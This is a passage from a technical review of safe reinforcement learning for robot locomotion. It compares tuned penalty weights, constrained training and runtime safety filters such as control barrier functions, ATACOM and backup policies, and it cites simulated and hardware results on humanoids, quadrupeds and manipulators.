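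Let $P(d)$ be the highest reward a policy can earn with an expected cost of at most $d$. Blend the best policy for a limit $d_1$ with the best policy for $d_2$, in proportions $\mu$ and $1-\mu$. The result earns the blended reward at no more than the blended cost, so

$$P(\mu d_1 + (1-\mu) d_2) \ge \mu P(d_1) + (1-\mu) P(d_2).$$

The graph of $P$ is therefore concave. It rises most steeply at first, when each extra unit of cost adds the most reward, and then levels off. At any point on the curve, we can draw a straight line that touches the curve and never falls below it. The slope of that line, in reward points per unit of cost, is the right penalty weight for that limit. With that weight, no policy scores higher than the constrained solution.

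The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that stays strictly within every limit. It assumes a choice among all possible policies, whereas a robot runs a neural network of fixed size. Paternain and colleagues show that the result still nearly holds if the network is flexible enough to approximate any policy.

They don't conclude that engineers should go back to penalties. No simple formula relates a weight to the cost of the resulting policy, and they write that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem.

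### Ties between behaviours

Under the theorem, no policy can score higher than the constrained solution, but another can tie with it. The two gaits tied at a weight of 0.5. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a patrol task. A robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves at random, with equal probability, solves the task exactly.

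Suppose the robot earns one point for each step at the base and, at each of two sites, a number of points per step equal to that site's weight. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the sites. If one site's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the robot stays at that site permanently. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, including one that never visits the second site.

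Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy that never acts at random, but the optimal policy under constraints often has to. When it does, a policy that doesn't solve the constrained problem also scores highest under the right weight.

Automatic multipliers swing back and forth here too, as they did with the two gaits. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this by updating the multipliers while the robot operates and feeding their current values to the policy. Each multiplier then records how far the robot has fallen behind on its required time in one region. In a simulation where four regions required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 test runs met every requirement. A network saved at the end of ordinary multiplier training has no such record, so at a tie it has no advantage over one trained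 with a fixed penalty.

For a walking robot, ties are probably a smaller problem than finding a suitable weight. An engineer who can't get the ideal mixture of gaits can settle for a single, slightly slower gait that stays within the limit, but still has to find a weight that produces it.

### Searching for the weight

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran the search for good weights that this objection takes for granted. They trained policies on eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, using 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, ten times each. For each of two cost limits per task, they chose the weight that best matched the limit and compared it with two automatic rules, the plain multiplier update and a version called PID control that also responds directly to how far the cost currently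 exceeds the limit.

| Method | Average cost over the limit | Best policy within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight | 7 of 16 cases | 2 of 16 |
| Plain multiplier update | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| PID update | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

In the one remaining case, all three exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best. The best weight varied with both the task and the limit, and some of the fixed weights performed badly. For a simulated four-legged robot with a limit of 25, the chosen weight gave an average return of about −2,600, while both automatic rules earned more than 3,300. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these poor results to the smoothed curves from which they read the weights. However, their training code also kept rescaling the costs so that a weight of 1 gave reward and cost equal influence, which helps in a way that a plain penalty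 term does not.

Trained policies departed from the theorem on a one-legged hopping task, where the curve of reward against cost flattened and then became steeper again above a cost of about 300. The best possible policies cannot produce such a curve, so either training didn't find them or the smoothing distorted the curve. If the dent in the curve is real, no fixed weight will reliably lead to the policies inside it.

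Searching over 25 values for a single penalty is practical. It takes just over six hours at 15 minutes a run, the training time that Seo and colleagues achieved for humanoids. With eight penalties and 25 values for each, trying every combination would take about 150 billion runs. Engineers instead change a few weights at a time and rely on experience, whereas a constrained method can adjust all its multipliers during one run.

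### When the robot or the algorithm changes

Even well-tuned weights are specific to one robot, because the right weight depends on how actions change the robot's state. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a study of faster training for legged robots, penalises squared joint torque with a weight of −0.0002 on three Unitree quadrupeds, but uses a weight more than a thousand times smaller for the knees and ankles of the Unitree G1 humanoid. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains one model for several quadrupeds but keeps the separate weights that earlier work optimised for each robot.

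Some differences in reward weights are matters of taste. In *GaitSpan* (2026), which trains humanoids to walk and run, the pose penalty on forward shoulder swing has a weight of 0.04 on the Booster T1 and 50 on the smaller Booster K1. The designers may have wanted the T1's arms to swing more freely.

However, there is good evidence that one compromise set of weights can work across many robots, at least for walking and copying movements. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) lists a single set for 13 humanoid models and variants weighing 18 to 66 kilograms, seven of which were tested on real hardware. *MimicAll* (2026), which trains different humanoids to copy recorded movements, also gives one set of tracking weights. These results don't show that all 13 humanoids would keep within the same torque limit, since the same weights can lead to different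 torques on different bodies.

The right penalty weights can depend on the algorithm, although in theory they should depend only on the problem. *FastTD3* (2025) reports that PPO and the faster FastTD3 produced notably different gaits when training a humanoid with the same reward. Stronger penalties gave a smoother gait with FastTD3, but with PPO they led to slow learning and a slow walk. Seo and colleagues later found that a simpler reward worked with PPO, FastTD3 and a third algorithm, on both the G1 and the Booster T1. A reward with fewer competing terms may be less sensitive to the choice of algorithm.

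### How leading groups train robots now

Some robots are still trained with long lists of penalties. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trains a quadruped with five reward terms and at least eight penalties, whose weights range from −5 for a tilted body to −0.00002 for force on the feet. Seo and colleagues use a much shorter list, adding a term only when the robot needs it. Their terms cover the commanded speed and turning rate, foot height, posture, the alignment of the feet, an upright torso, smooth actions and not falling. The penalties start weak and grow as the simulated robots stay up longer. They therefore adjust automatically, but in response to episode length rather than any limit.

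Recordings of human movement have shortened the list further. In motion tracking, the robot earns reward for matching a recorded person's pose and speed, so the recording specifies much of what an engineer would otherwise describe with penalties. *BeyondMimic* (2025) gives its tracking terms equal weights and adds as few as three penalties. *BlinkMimic* (2026) penalises only abrupt changes of action, and trains a simulated G1 to follow 40 recordings totalling nearly two and a half hours. *UniAct* (2025) penalises unwanted contacts and joints that pass their limits, and uses the same settings for every movement. *T-GMP* (2026) also trains a network to score how closely a humanoid's movement resembles the recordings, which reportedly makes the policy much less sensitive to the other reward weights.

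Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute also rely on weighted rewards. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for two versions of the Atlas humanoid and for the G1, with penalties on torque, sliding feet and abrupt actions. A comparison policy trained without human recordings was about as robust and responsive, but its gait was less natural. They write that swinging arms, straight knees and landing on the heel are hard to obtain through reward engineering alone, so they used about three hours of motion capture.

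This replaces some of the tuning with data collection. When the robot sidestepped poorly, Zhang and colleagues recorded more sidestepping. Kim and colleagues had earlier objected that imitation restricts a robot to movements in the available data, and one of the HuMBLE experiments supports this objection. A policy that practised only the recorded movements fell over when told to step sideways. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues had half of the simulated robots practise arbitrary commands while the other half copied the recordings.

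All this weakens the complaint that rewards take months to tune, at least for tasks that a person can demonstrate. It is less helpful to an engineer who needs to keep a joint below its rated torque on 98% of time steps, because using fewer penalties doesn't give more direct control over that percentage.

### Letting a language model tune the reward

If the main difficulty in tuning rewards is the labour, a machine could do it. Earlier systems such as Eureka used language models to write reward code, which sometimes matched or beat human designs. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an AI agent that worked more like an engineer, finding reward terms for a quadruped in openly available code, then adapting and tuning them.

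*MAPL* (2026) is more sceptical of rewards written by language models, arguing that the models have a limited understanding of numerical reward values, so their rewards still need repeated revision and substantial manual tuning. MAPL instead trains a scoring model for each objective from comparisons between pairs of simulated runs.

*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses the language models GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 to propose the form of each requirement, but takes the numbers from recordings of an expert controller. The requirements are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "a lifted foot returns to the ground within so many seconds". The program discards any proposed requirement that the expert systematically breaks, and the reward measures the margin by which the robot satisfies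 the rest. All tests so far have been in simulation.

These formulas contain thresholds in physical units, so the method resembles the Sony group's idea of using constraints as rewards. An automatic tuner needs to know what counts as acceptable. If an engineer tells an agent to adjust the penalties until torque violations fall below 2%, the engineer has set a cost limit. The agent then adjusts the penalties between training runs, as a multiplier does during a run. The agent may be more useful, since it can also rewrite a badly chosen term.

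### Tuned rewards against constraints on one humanoid

Panchal and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same robot, a Unitree G1. Their method, DeCap, builds on CaT but sets separate limits for the arms and for the legs and waist, because the arms should stay steady enough to carry things while the legs need freedom to react to the ground. The limits cover torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and the action rate, which is how fast the policy changes its commands to the joints. The acceleration limit is 20 radians per second squared for the arms and 600 for the legs and waist.

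Unlike CaT, DeCap puts pressure on a policy before it breaks a limit. If $\hat{c}$ is a quantity divided by its limit, the probability of termination between 70% and 100% of the limit is

$$\delta = p^{\max}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{\hat{c} - 0.7}{0.3}\right)^{2}\right].$$

For an arm joint, $p^{\max}$ is 0.5. At 85% of the limit, the fraction is one half, so $\delta$ is 0.375. $\delta$ reaches 0.5 at the limit and rises towards 1 beyond it.

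Panchal and colleagues compared DeCap with two reward-based policies. One simply penalised changes in action, and the other, the "tuned rewards" policy, also penalised changes in how fast the action changed. They also compared it with CaT, LCP (which discourages networks whose output changes sharply with their input) and their own reproduction of KAIST's logarithmic barrier. The table gives the share of simulated time steps on which at least one joint in the group exceeded its limit. The return measures only how well the robot followed the commanded velocity.

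| Method | Arm acceleration | Leg and waist acceleration | Arm action rate | Leg and waist action rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 7.90% | 5.10% | 6.20% | 6.80% | 39.0 |
| LCP | 0.92% | 2.09% | 1.24% | 1.26% | 30.7 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 0.89% | 3.22% | 0.15% | 1.22% | 32.0 |
| CaT | 0.31% | 0.18% | 1.43% | 0.25% | 34.2 |
| Tuned rewards | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.18% | 0.31% | 36.0 |
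| DeCap | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.13% | 35.0 |

This is a strong result for tuned rewards. One better-chosen penalty cut violations from 5–8% of steps to at most 0.31%, even though the policy was never given the limits. The tuned policy had fewer violations than CaT and the logarithmic barrier on most measures, and a higher return than either. DeCap did better still, but by a large margin only in the action rate of the legs and waist.

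CaT was at a disadvantage, however, because Panchal and colleagues trained it with the leg limits for the whole body. Its arms could accelerate 30 times harder than DeCap's before it lost any reward, and its 1.43% violation rate was measured against an arm limit four times tighter than the one used in its training. Separate limits for the arms and legs probably account for most of DeCap's improvement. The average action rate in the arms was 1.63 radians per second for CaT, 0.83 for a version of DeCap without the early pressure, and 0.65 for the full method.

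The tuned rewards also treated every joint alike. An engineer could give the arms a heavier smoothness penalty than the legs, and *GaitSpan* already sets weights joint by joint. Panchal and colleagues didn't test this, so their results can't separate the benefit of constraints from the benefit of treating arms and legs differently.

DeCap still needed tuning. It kept eight weighted reward terms and replaced the smoothness penalties with eight limits, two maximum termination probabilities and two settings for the early pressure. When that pressure began at 50% of the limit instead of 70%, training collapsed and arm acceleration violations rose from 0.10% to 3.5% of steps. A steeper rise in the pressure cut all four violation rates to 0.05% or less but raised the average speed error from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second.

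#### On the physical robot

Panchal and colleagues then ran DeCap, CaT and the tuned rewards on a real G1, averaging three walks along identical trajectories for each. CaT and the tuned rewards were nearly indistinguishable, with arm action rates of 0.27 and 0.25 radians per second. DeCap's rate was 2.5 times lower than with tuned rewards, at 0.10, but each method had only three runs and a spread of about 0.1. The difference in arm acceleration is more convincing, at 1.75 for DeCap and 3.82 for tuned rewards, with a spread below 0.2 for both. In the legs and waist, action rates were almost the same, but DeCap used 27% less energy than the tuned rewards.

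These averages measure how smoothly the robot moved. Panchal and colleagues report no violation rates from the hardware, so readers can't tell how often any of the three policies broke its limits on the real robot.

### Changing the ground and the load

Supporters of constraints reply that a reward tuned well for one place can work badly in another. Panchal and colleagues argue that on rough ground, the reward terms for following commands outweigh the fixed penalties, and the robot moves less smoothly. They walked the G1 over carpet, grass, gravel and slopes in both directions, three times on each, with motion sensors on its head, torso and wrist. The robot shook less with DeCap than with the tuned rewards at every sensor on every surface, by 18% to 33% at the wrist.

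That isn't quite the same as coping better with a change of terrain. The table compares shaking on carpet and on gravel, in radians per second.

| Sensor | Tuned rewards, carpet | Tuned rewards, gravel | DeCap, carpet | DeCap, gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.40 | 0.61 (+53%) | 0.28 | 0.56 (+100%) |
| Torso | 0.34 | 0.58 (+71%) | 0.32 | 0.49 (+53%) |
| Wrist | 0.51 | 0.68 (+33%) | 0.41 | 0.56 (+37%) |

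DeCap was steadier to begin with, but gravel increased its shaking by about the same proportion. The gravel results varied widely, with spreads of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 around averages of 0.5 to 0.7. CaT, which also has explicit limits, shook more than the policy trained with tuned rewards on carpet and grass and about the same amount elsewhere, so explicit limits were evidently not enough to make a policy steady on new ground.

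The payload test favours constraints more clearly. Panchal and colleagues fixed a 1.2-kilogram weight to the robot's right hand, a load that none of the policies had been trained with. DeCap completed all its runs unaided, while the operator had to step in to keep a baseline policy stable. Panchal and colleagues don't report the number of runs or how often the operator intervened. They also concede that a robot with different motors may need new limits, so moving DeCap to another robot could still require tuning.

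## The view that limits must be enforced while the machine runs

Once training with constraints or tuned rewards ends, the motors carry out whatever the policy network outputs. Roboticists who hold the third view want a mechanism between the network and the motors that checks or modifies every action.

Averaging is only one of their objections to cost limits. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that constrained training offers safety only once it has converged, and even then only in probability. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, conclude from this that a robot trained this way cannot safely keep learning after deployment, although worn motors or changed surroundings may require it to. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body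 Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, are more concerned about the simulator's errors, which cause unpredictable violations on the real robot. Engineers then return to the simulator and retune by intuition.

### Filters built on control barrier functions

A filter takes the action that the policy proposes and passes on the nearest action that keeps the robot safe. To decide which actions qualify, engineers define a control barrier function $h(s)$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then enforces

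$$\dot h(s,u) \ge -\alpha(h(s)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the action $u$, and $\alpha$ is a function that is zero at zero and rises with $h$. The robot may approach the edge, but only at a speed that shrinks as it gets closer. If the policy proposes $u_r$, the filter chooses the $u$ that minimises $\|u-u_r\|^2$ among the actions that satisfy the inequality. This is a quadratic program, which the computer solves again at every control step.

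Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and $h$ is its distance $d$ from the wall in metres. With $\alpha(d) = 2d$, the robot may approach at no more than $2d$ metres per second. If the policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second, the filter does nothing until the robot is 50 centimetres away. At 10 centimetres, it limits the speed to 0.2 metres per second. Within those 50 centimetres, the distance shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

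The filter requires the distance and a model of how the robot responds to a command. The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A real robot travelling at 1 metre per second with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop. If the filter's model assumes twice that braking power, the calculated stopping distance is only 12.5 centimetres and the filter may brake too late. For machines like this, engineers have to limit a combination of position and speed. The motors must also be strong enough to satisfy the inequality, because the quadratic program has no solution if no available action does so.

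### ATACOM

Liu and colleagues' method, ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold), changes what the policy's actions mean, instead of correcting unsafe ones afterwards, so that every possible output corresponds to a safe movement.

The engineer writes each limit as $k(s) \le 0$. ATACOM adds a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$, which measures the room left, and turns the limit into an equation:

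$$c(s,\mu) = k(s) + \mu = 0.$$

The combinations of $s$ and $\mu$ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The robot stays on this surface, and therefore within its limits, if it moves only in directions tangent to the surface. ATACOM also makes $\mu$ change more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so $\mu$ never reaches zero.

For a robot whose motion follows $\dot s = f(s) + G(s)u_s$, the command is

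$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J^{\dagger}\psi - \lambda J^{\dagger}c + Bu.$$

Here $u$ is the policy's output, $u_s$ is the command to the robot and $u_\mu$ controls the slack. The matrix $J$ describes how the two commands change $c$, and its pseudoinverse $J^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest command that produces a required change. The first term cancels $\psi$, the drift towards or away from the limit that would occur without any command, such as when an obstacle moves closer. The second term pulls the robot back if it has left the surface. In the third term, the columns of $B$ are the tangent directions, so the policy chooses only how far to move along each.

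For the robot and the wall, ATACOM multiplies the proposed speed by $a/\sqrt{1+a^2}$, where $a = e^{\beta d}-1$ and $\beta$ sets how late the slowing starts. The table gives the resulting speeds in metres per second when the proposed speed is 1 and $\beta$ is 10.

| Distance from wall | Barrier filter, approaching | ATACOM, approaching | Barrier filter, backing away | ATACOM, backing away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
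| 50 cm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 cm | 0.20 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 1 cm | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The approach speeds depend on the chosen settings. The last column shows a weakness of the original ATACOM: it slows the robot's retreat from a limit as much as its approach, so a robot that has learned to stay near a limit has difficulty leaving. Magliano and colleagues fix this by ignoring any limit that the proposed action would move away from. This change made learning significantly faster in several simulated tasks.

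Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with a barrier filter on a simulated quadrotor that followed a figure of eight between walls. ATACOM was safer and coped better with random disturbances. They attribute this to ATACOM changing actions gradually, whereas the filter changes an action only when it would break the inequality.

#### Learning air hockey on a real robot

Liu and colleagues then used ATACOM to let a real seven-joint KUKA arm continue learning air hockey. The arm had to hit a puck into the opposite goal from a random starting position. Twenty-one constraints kept the joints within their ranges, the hand at the right height and inside the table's edges, and the rest of the arm clear of the table.

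Liu and colleagues first trained the policy in simulation, where it scored on 87% of attempts. On the real table it scored on 12%, because small errors in the simulation of the arm and puck sent shots off target. Training from scratch on the real robot would have taken more than 100 hours, so they continued training the simulated policy there for 3,000 attempts over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each shot. They began with 100 attempts that retrained only the network that predicts future reward, because the predictions it had learned in simulation were badly wrong.

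They tested the policy on 100 shots after every 500 attempts. Its success rate fell at first but reached 71% by the end, compared with 30% for a conventional motion planner. The planner hit the puck faster, at 1.23 metres per second against 0.97. The largest constraint violation in these tests was close to zero.

The experiment followed only one arm through one long training run, but enforcement kept that arm practically within its limits even while the policy changed substantially on the physical machine and got worse for a while. Trained limits alone do not offer this protection, though enforcement did not make the policy good at air hockey.

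#### When ATACOM's model is wrong

ATACOM needs an accurate model of the parts of the robot it controls and a smooth formula for each limit. It also needs at least as many independent controls as there are limits the robot reaches at once. Liu and colleagues prove that violations stay bounded if disturbances and model errors are bounded, the correction is strong enough, and the motors can deliver it.

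Researchers tested the effect of a wrong model in simulated air hockey by changing the joint speeds that ATACOM assumed the arm could reach. With the correct speeds, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation. These violations happened mainly because the policy acted only 50 times a second and the arm followed its commands imperfectly. Underestimating the speeds by 10% to 50% generally caused fewer violations than overestimating them by the same amounts, but it made the shots slower. Overestimating the speeds led ATACOM to issue commands that the arm couldn't carry out, and the truncated movements broke the limits.

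Missing information about the surroundings hurt performance more. In another simulation, a robot had to reach a target among ten obstacles that circled at up to the robot's own top speed. It succeeded in 90% of 1,000 runs when ATACOM was given the obstacles' exact velocities. The rate fell to 64% when ATACOM estimated the velocities from noisy positions and to 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Even with exact velocities, the robot sometimes collided because the obstacles left it no safe action.

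### A backup policy for a running quadruped

Another approach lets the main policy control the robot until danger is near, then switches to a backup. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to run a Unitree Go1 quadruped between obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. Most earlier legged robots that avoided obstacles stayed below 1 metre per second.

Their "agile" policy learned in simulation to reach a goal quickly, with a penalty of 100 points for collisions. Since this doesn't guarantee safety, they trained a second network to predict whether the agile policy was about to fail. It estimates a reach-avoid value $V$, which for a state $s$ followed by $s'$ satisfies

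$$V(s) = \max\{\zeta(s),\, \min\{l(s),\, V(s')\}\}.$$

The function $\zeta$ is positive in a collision and negative otherwise, while $l$ is positive until the robot reaches its goal. If the agile policy will reach the goal without hitting anything, $V$ is zero or negative. If a collision comes first, $V$ is positive at every step before it, so the network can warn of the collision while the robot still has time to react. The network learned from 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy.

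On the robot, control passes back and forth as follows:

1. A network converts the camera's depth image into distances along 11 horizontal rays, spread over 45 degrees to either side.
2. The value network estimates $V$ from these distances, the robot's velocity and the position of the goal.
3. If $V$ is below −0.05, the agile policy stays in control.
4. Otherwise, the program searches for a body velocity that brings $V$ back below −0.05 while taking the robot as close to the goal as possible.
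5. A recovery policy, trained to change velocity very quickly, carries out that command until the agile policy is safe again.

The search in the fourth step uses a Lagrange multiplier, as constrained training does, but applies it to the robot's current situation.

Lindahl (2024) describes physical tests in which people jumped in front of the robot and researchers put rubbish bins and pushchairs in its path. In a dim corridor with people moving about, the robot averaged 1.5 metres per second.

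The method needs no equations of motion, but it relies on the value network being accurate and the recovery policy being able to do what the search requires, and neither is guaranteed. In one version, the training data marked only the moment of collision as a failure, and the network missed collisions at the sides of obstacles. Marking the ten steps before each collision with gradually rising values fixed this. The rays also can't detect anything approaching from behind. The switch protects only against collisions, so limits on torque, joint speed and joint angle are still penalty terms in the reward.

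Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* describes a similar pair of policies for training on a physical robot. A recovery policy takes over when the robot is close to an unsafe state. The aim is for the robot never to fall while the other policy learns.

### An optimiser between the policy and the motors

Wang and colleagues use a detailed physical model to turn a policy's output into feasible motor commands. Their robot, Elspider-Air, has six legs, 18 joints and a mass of about 30 kilograms. From the policy's joint targets, an optimiser calculates accelerations, ground forces and torques together, following a strict order of priority:

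1. Obey the equations of motion and stay within the torque and joint-angle limits.
2. Follow the policy's target positions.
3. Keep the standing feet from slipping and their forces within what the ground can support.
4. Reduce the rolling, pitching and bouncing of the body.

The optimiser solves one quadratic program per priority level, and no level may worsen the result of a higher one. If a joint target needs more torque than the limit allows, the optimiser therefore keeps to the limit and does not fully track the target. Preventing slips ranks below following the policy, so the optimiser can act to prevent them only where this doesn't make it follow the policy less closely.

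In simulation, Wang and colleagues had the robot cross a 20-degree slope ten times and climb stairs ten times. They counted foot slips of more than 4 centimetres, collisions at the joints and torques above 20 newton-metres. For comparison, they used two unconstrained reinforcement learning policies, one of which could adapt to the terrain, and a conventional controller with no learning.

| Controller | Slips | Joint collisions | Excess torque | Top speed | Climbed the stairs |
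|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 m/s | No |
| Basic policy | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2.2 m/s | No |
| Adaptive policy | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2.4 m/s | Yes |
| Policy with optimiser | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.3 m/s | Yes |

The optimiser cut hazardous events from 14 to 3 with almost no loss of speed. The conventional controller had only 2, but it couldn't climb the stairs. The comparison didn't include policies trained with constraints, such as KAIST's, so it is evidence that enforcing limits while the machine runs is better than having none, but not that it is better than training with them.

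A test on the physical robot better isolates the optimiser's effect, because Wang and colleagues ran the same policy with and without it. They covered the floor with oiled plastic film, wrapped the robot's feet in plastic and commanded it to walk at 1 metre per second. With an ordinary joint controller, the robot took a second to reach that speed, and after about eight seconds it slipped badly, exceeded its torque limit and had a joint collision. With the optimiser, it reached that speed in 0.3 seconds and had no collisions or excess torque. The robot also walked outdoors on ice, sand, deep snow and stairs.

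The optimiser needs as inputs the robot's masses and dimensions, which feet are on the ground, and how slippery or soft the ground is. A separate network estimates the friction and foot contacts while the robot walks. In another test on the oiled floor, Wang and colleagues set the friction by hand and found that assuming a lower value reduced slipping and lengthened each effective step. If the estimate is too high, the optimiser could choose sideways forces that the ground can't provide.

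### Commands that cannot exceed an actuator's limits

Some limits concern only the command itself, and the last layer of the policy network can enforce these without a physical model. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, do this for the amount by which a joint's target position may change in one control step. If the network outputs $u$ for a joint, the new target is

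$$a = a_{\text{prev}} + R\,\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+u^2}}.$$

The fraction always lies between −1 and 1. $R$ is the largest permitted change or the distance to the joint's position limit in the direction of movement, whichever is smaller. Suppose a joint is at 0.9 radians, with a position limit of 1.0 and a permitted change of 0.2 per step. If the joint moves up, $R$ is 0.1, so even a very large output can't take the target past 1.0. If it moves down, $R$ is 0.2.

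Earlier squashing methods gave all joints a single radius, which had to suit the slowest one. For two joints with limits of 0.2 and 0.5, the resulting circle covers only 31% of the permitted rectangle, and the share shrinks as joints are added. This matters on the Unitree H1 humanoid, whose hips are allowed to change their targets 2.2 times as fast as its ankles.

In simulated tests on four standard robot bodies, every squashing method stayed within its rate limits at every step. On a four-legged body, with one of the two learning algorithms tested, the new method had an average return of 3,112, compared with 1,448 for the single-radius version and 2,719 for a simpler method that also treats each joint separately. The lead over the simpler method is less certain because the new method's results varied by about 790 between training runs.

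The method needs only the previous command and the figures on the actuator's data sheet. If the data sheet overstates a limit, the policy can still overload the motor. Even with correct figures, the method limits only the target position, so a hard landing can push the joint past its limit or require too much torque, and the robot can fall over.

### The reply from the training-only side

An obvious objection is that enforcement works best where engineers already have a good model. They know the equations of motion well for an arm on a fixed base, like the air hockey robot. A walking robot can move its body only by pushing on the ground, and the forces available change whenever a foot lands, slips or lifts. He and colleagues argue that mismatches between the model and the robot, together with computing time, prevent model-based controllers from moving robots with agility. Magliano and colleagues,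 who favour enforcement, concede that methods of this type usually need accurate models or hand-made functions and can be overly conservative.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Magliano's master's thesis, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Quadruped Robot Locomotion*, which two of ATACOM's developers helped supervise. Magliano applied ATACOM to a simulated Unitree A1. ATACOM assumes that each joint moves at the commanded speed, but the actual speed lags while the controller catches up. The height limits were also based on the body's height above the robot's lowest foot, which is correct only while a foot is on the ground.

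In one experiment, the robot's body had to stay at least 5 centimetres above the ground, compared with its normal height of about 22 centimetres. With the original ATACOM, the robot learned to stay at the limit and kept dipping slightly below it. The version that slows only movements towards a limit solved this. With a limit of 15 centimetres, however, the robot still spent nearly 90% of its time too low. After Magliano strengthened the correction, this fell to about 25%.

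Magliano also separately tested a maximum height of 15 centimetres and a minimum of 35. Violations almost disappeared if breaches of up to 10 centimetres for the maximum and 15 for the minimum did not count. These margins are too wide to support the thesis's claim of safety within a margin, because the robot's normal average height of 22 centimetres would be acceptable under either limit. Training with constraints took about five times as long as training without them, mainly because the software failed to process the simulated robots in parallel.

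Wang and colleagues' hexapod shows that a model-based layer can work on a legged robot, even on ice. But it needs much more information than ATACOM had, including estimates of friction and foot contact. Limits learned in training need none of this information while the robot runs, which is their main advantage on machines that are hard to model.

### Combining training and enforcement

The two approaches are compatible, and the policy should probably train with the enforcement mechanism already in place. Liao and colleagues compared their squashing method with a filter that corrected actions but didn't pass the corrections to the network that predicts future reward. On a simulated hopping robot, both methods stayed within the rate limits, but the filter's average return was 849, against 3,312 for squashing.

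Wang and colleagues divide the limits between training and use. Their robot learns in simulation under the equations of motion and the torque limits, while rewards shape the rest of its behaviour. They add the joint-angle limits, ground constraints and body stabilisation only on the real robot, where these can be changed without retraining. For example, they narrowed the hip joint's permitted swing from 40 to 15 degrees. The legs had to swing faster to compensate, and if the range is too small, the robot can't reach its target speed.

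The constraint can also be learned from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) gives ATACOM a trained network that estimates the distance to complicated shapes, such as a person. A later version, D-ATACOM, learns to predict future violations under the current policy and gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Learning the constraint removes the need for a formula, but it makes safety depend on the network's predictions, as in *Agile But Safe*.

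Liu and colleagues suggest a limit on cumulative cost for dangers that develop over many steps. Their robot could get trapped between moving obstacles because ATACOM considers only the current step, and each step into the gap was safe on its own. Training with a cost limit could teach the robot to go around.

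## Whether constraints reduce engineering work

Supporters of constraints say they reduce the tuning engineers have to do. Kim and colleagues tested this most directly, by counting training rounds on a small example and by moving a finished set-up to another robot. The Sony team compared constraints with five rewards they wrote by hand, and researchers at a video game company searched through hundreds of penalty weights. All these comparisons favour constraints, but the people who ran each one had also designed the constrained method.

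### Nine training rounds against three

The KAIST example begins with a tutorial for the simulator RaiSim. A simulated robot earns reward for moving forward at more than 1 metre per second and for using little torque. It learns to move, but parts of it other than the feet hit things, its feet slide, and it doesn't trot (move diagonal pairs of legs together). Kim and colleagues removed these three faults one at a time, first with penalty terms and then with constraints.

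| Training round | Change | Velocity reward | Body contact | Foot slip | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.94 | 32% | 1.10 m/s | 50% |
| Penalties 1 | Contact weight 1 | 0.95 | 21% | 0.96 m/s | 52% |
| Penalties 2 | Contact weight 100 | 0.94 | 2% | 2.10 m/s | 50% |
| Penalties 3 | Contact weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0% | 1.23 m/s | 49% |
| Penalties 4 | Slip weight 1 | 0.95 | 0% | 1.28 m/s | 50% |
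| Penalties 5 | Slip weight 100 | 0.96 | 0% | 0.17 m/s | 50% |
| Penalties 6 | Slip weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0% | 0.05 m/s | 50% |
| Penalties 7 | Slip weight 1,000 | 0.92 | 0% | 0.09 m/s | 50% |
| Penalties 8 | Gait weight 100 | 0.91 | 0% | 0.12 m/s | 49% |
| Penalties 9 | Gait weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0% | 0.12 m/s | 3% |
| Constraints 1 | Contact limit 2.5% | 0.96 | 0% | 1.44 m/s | 51% |
| Constraints 2 | Slip limit 0.1 m/s | 0.95 | 0% | 0.05 m/s | 50% |
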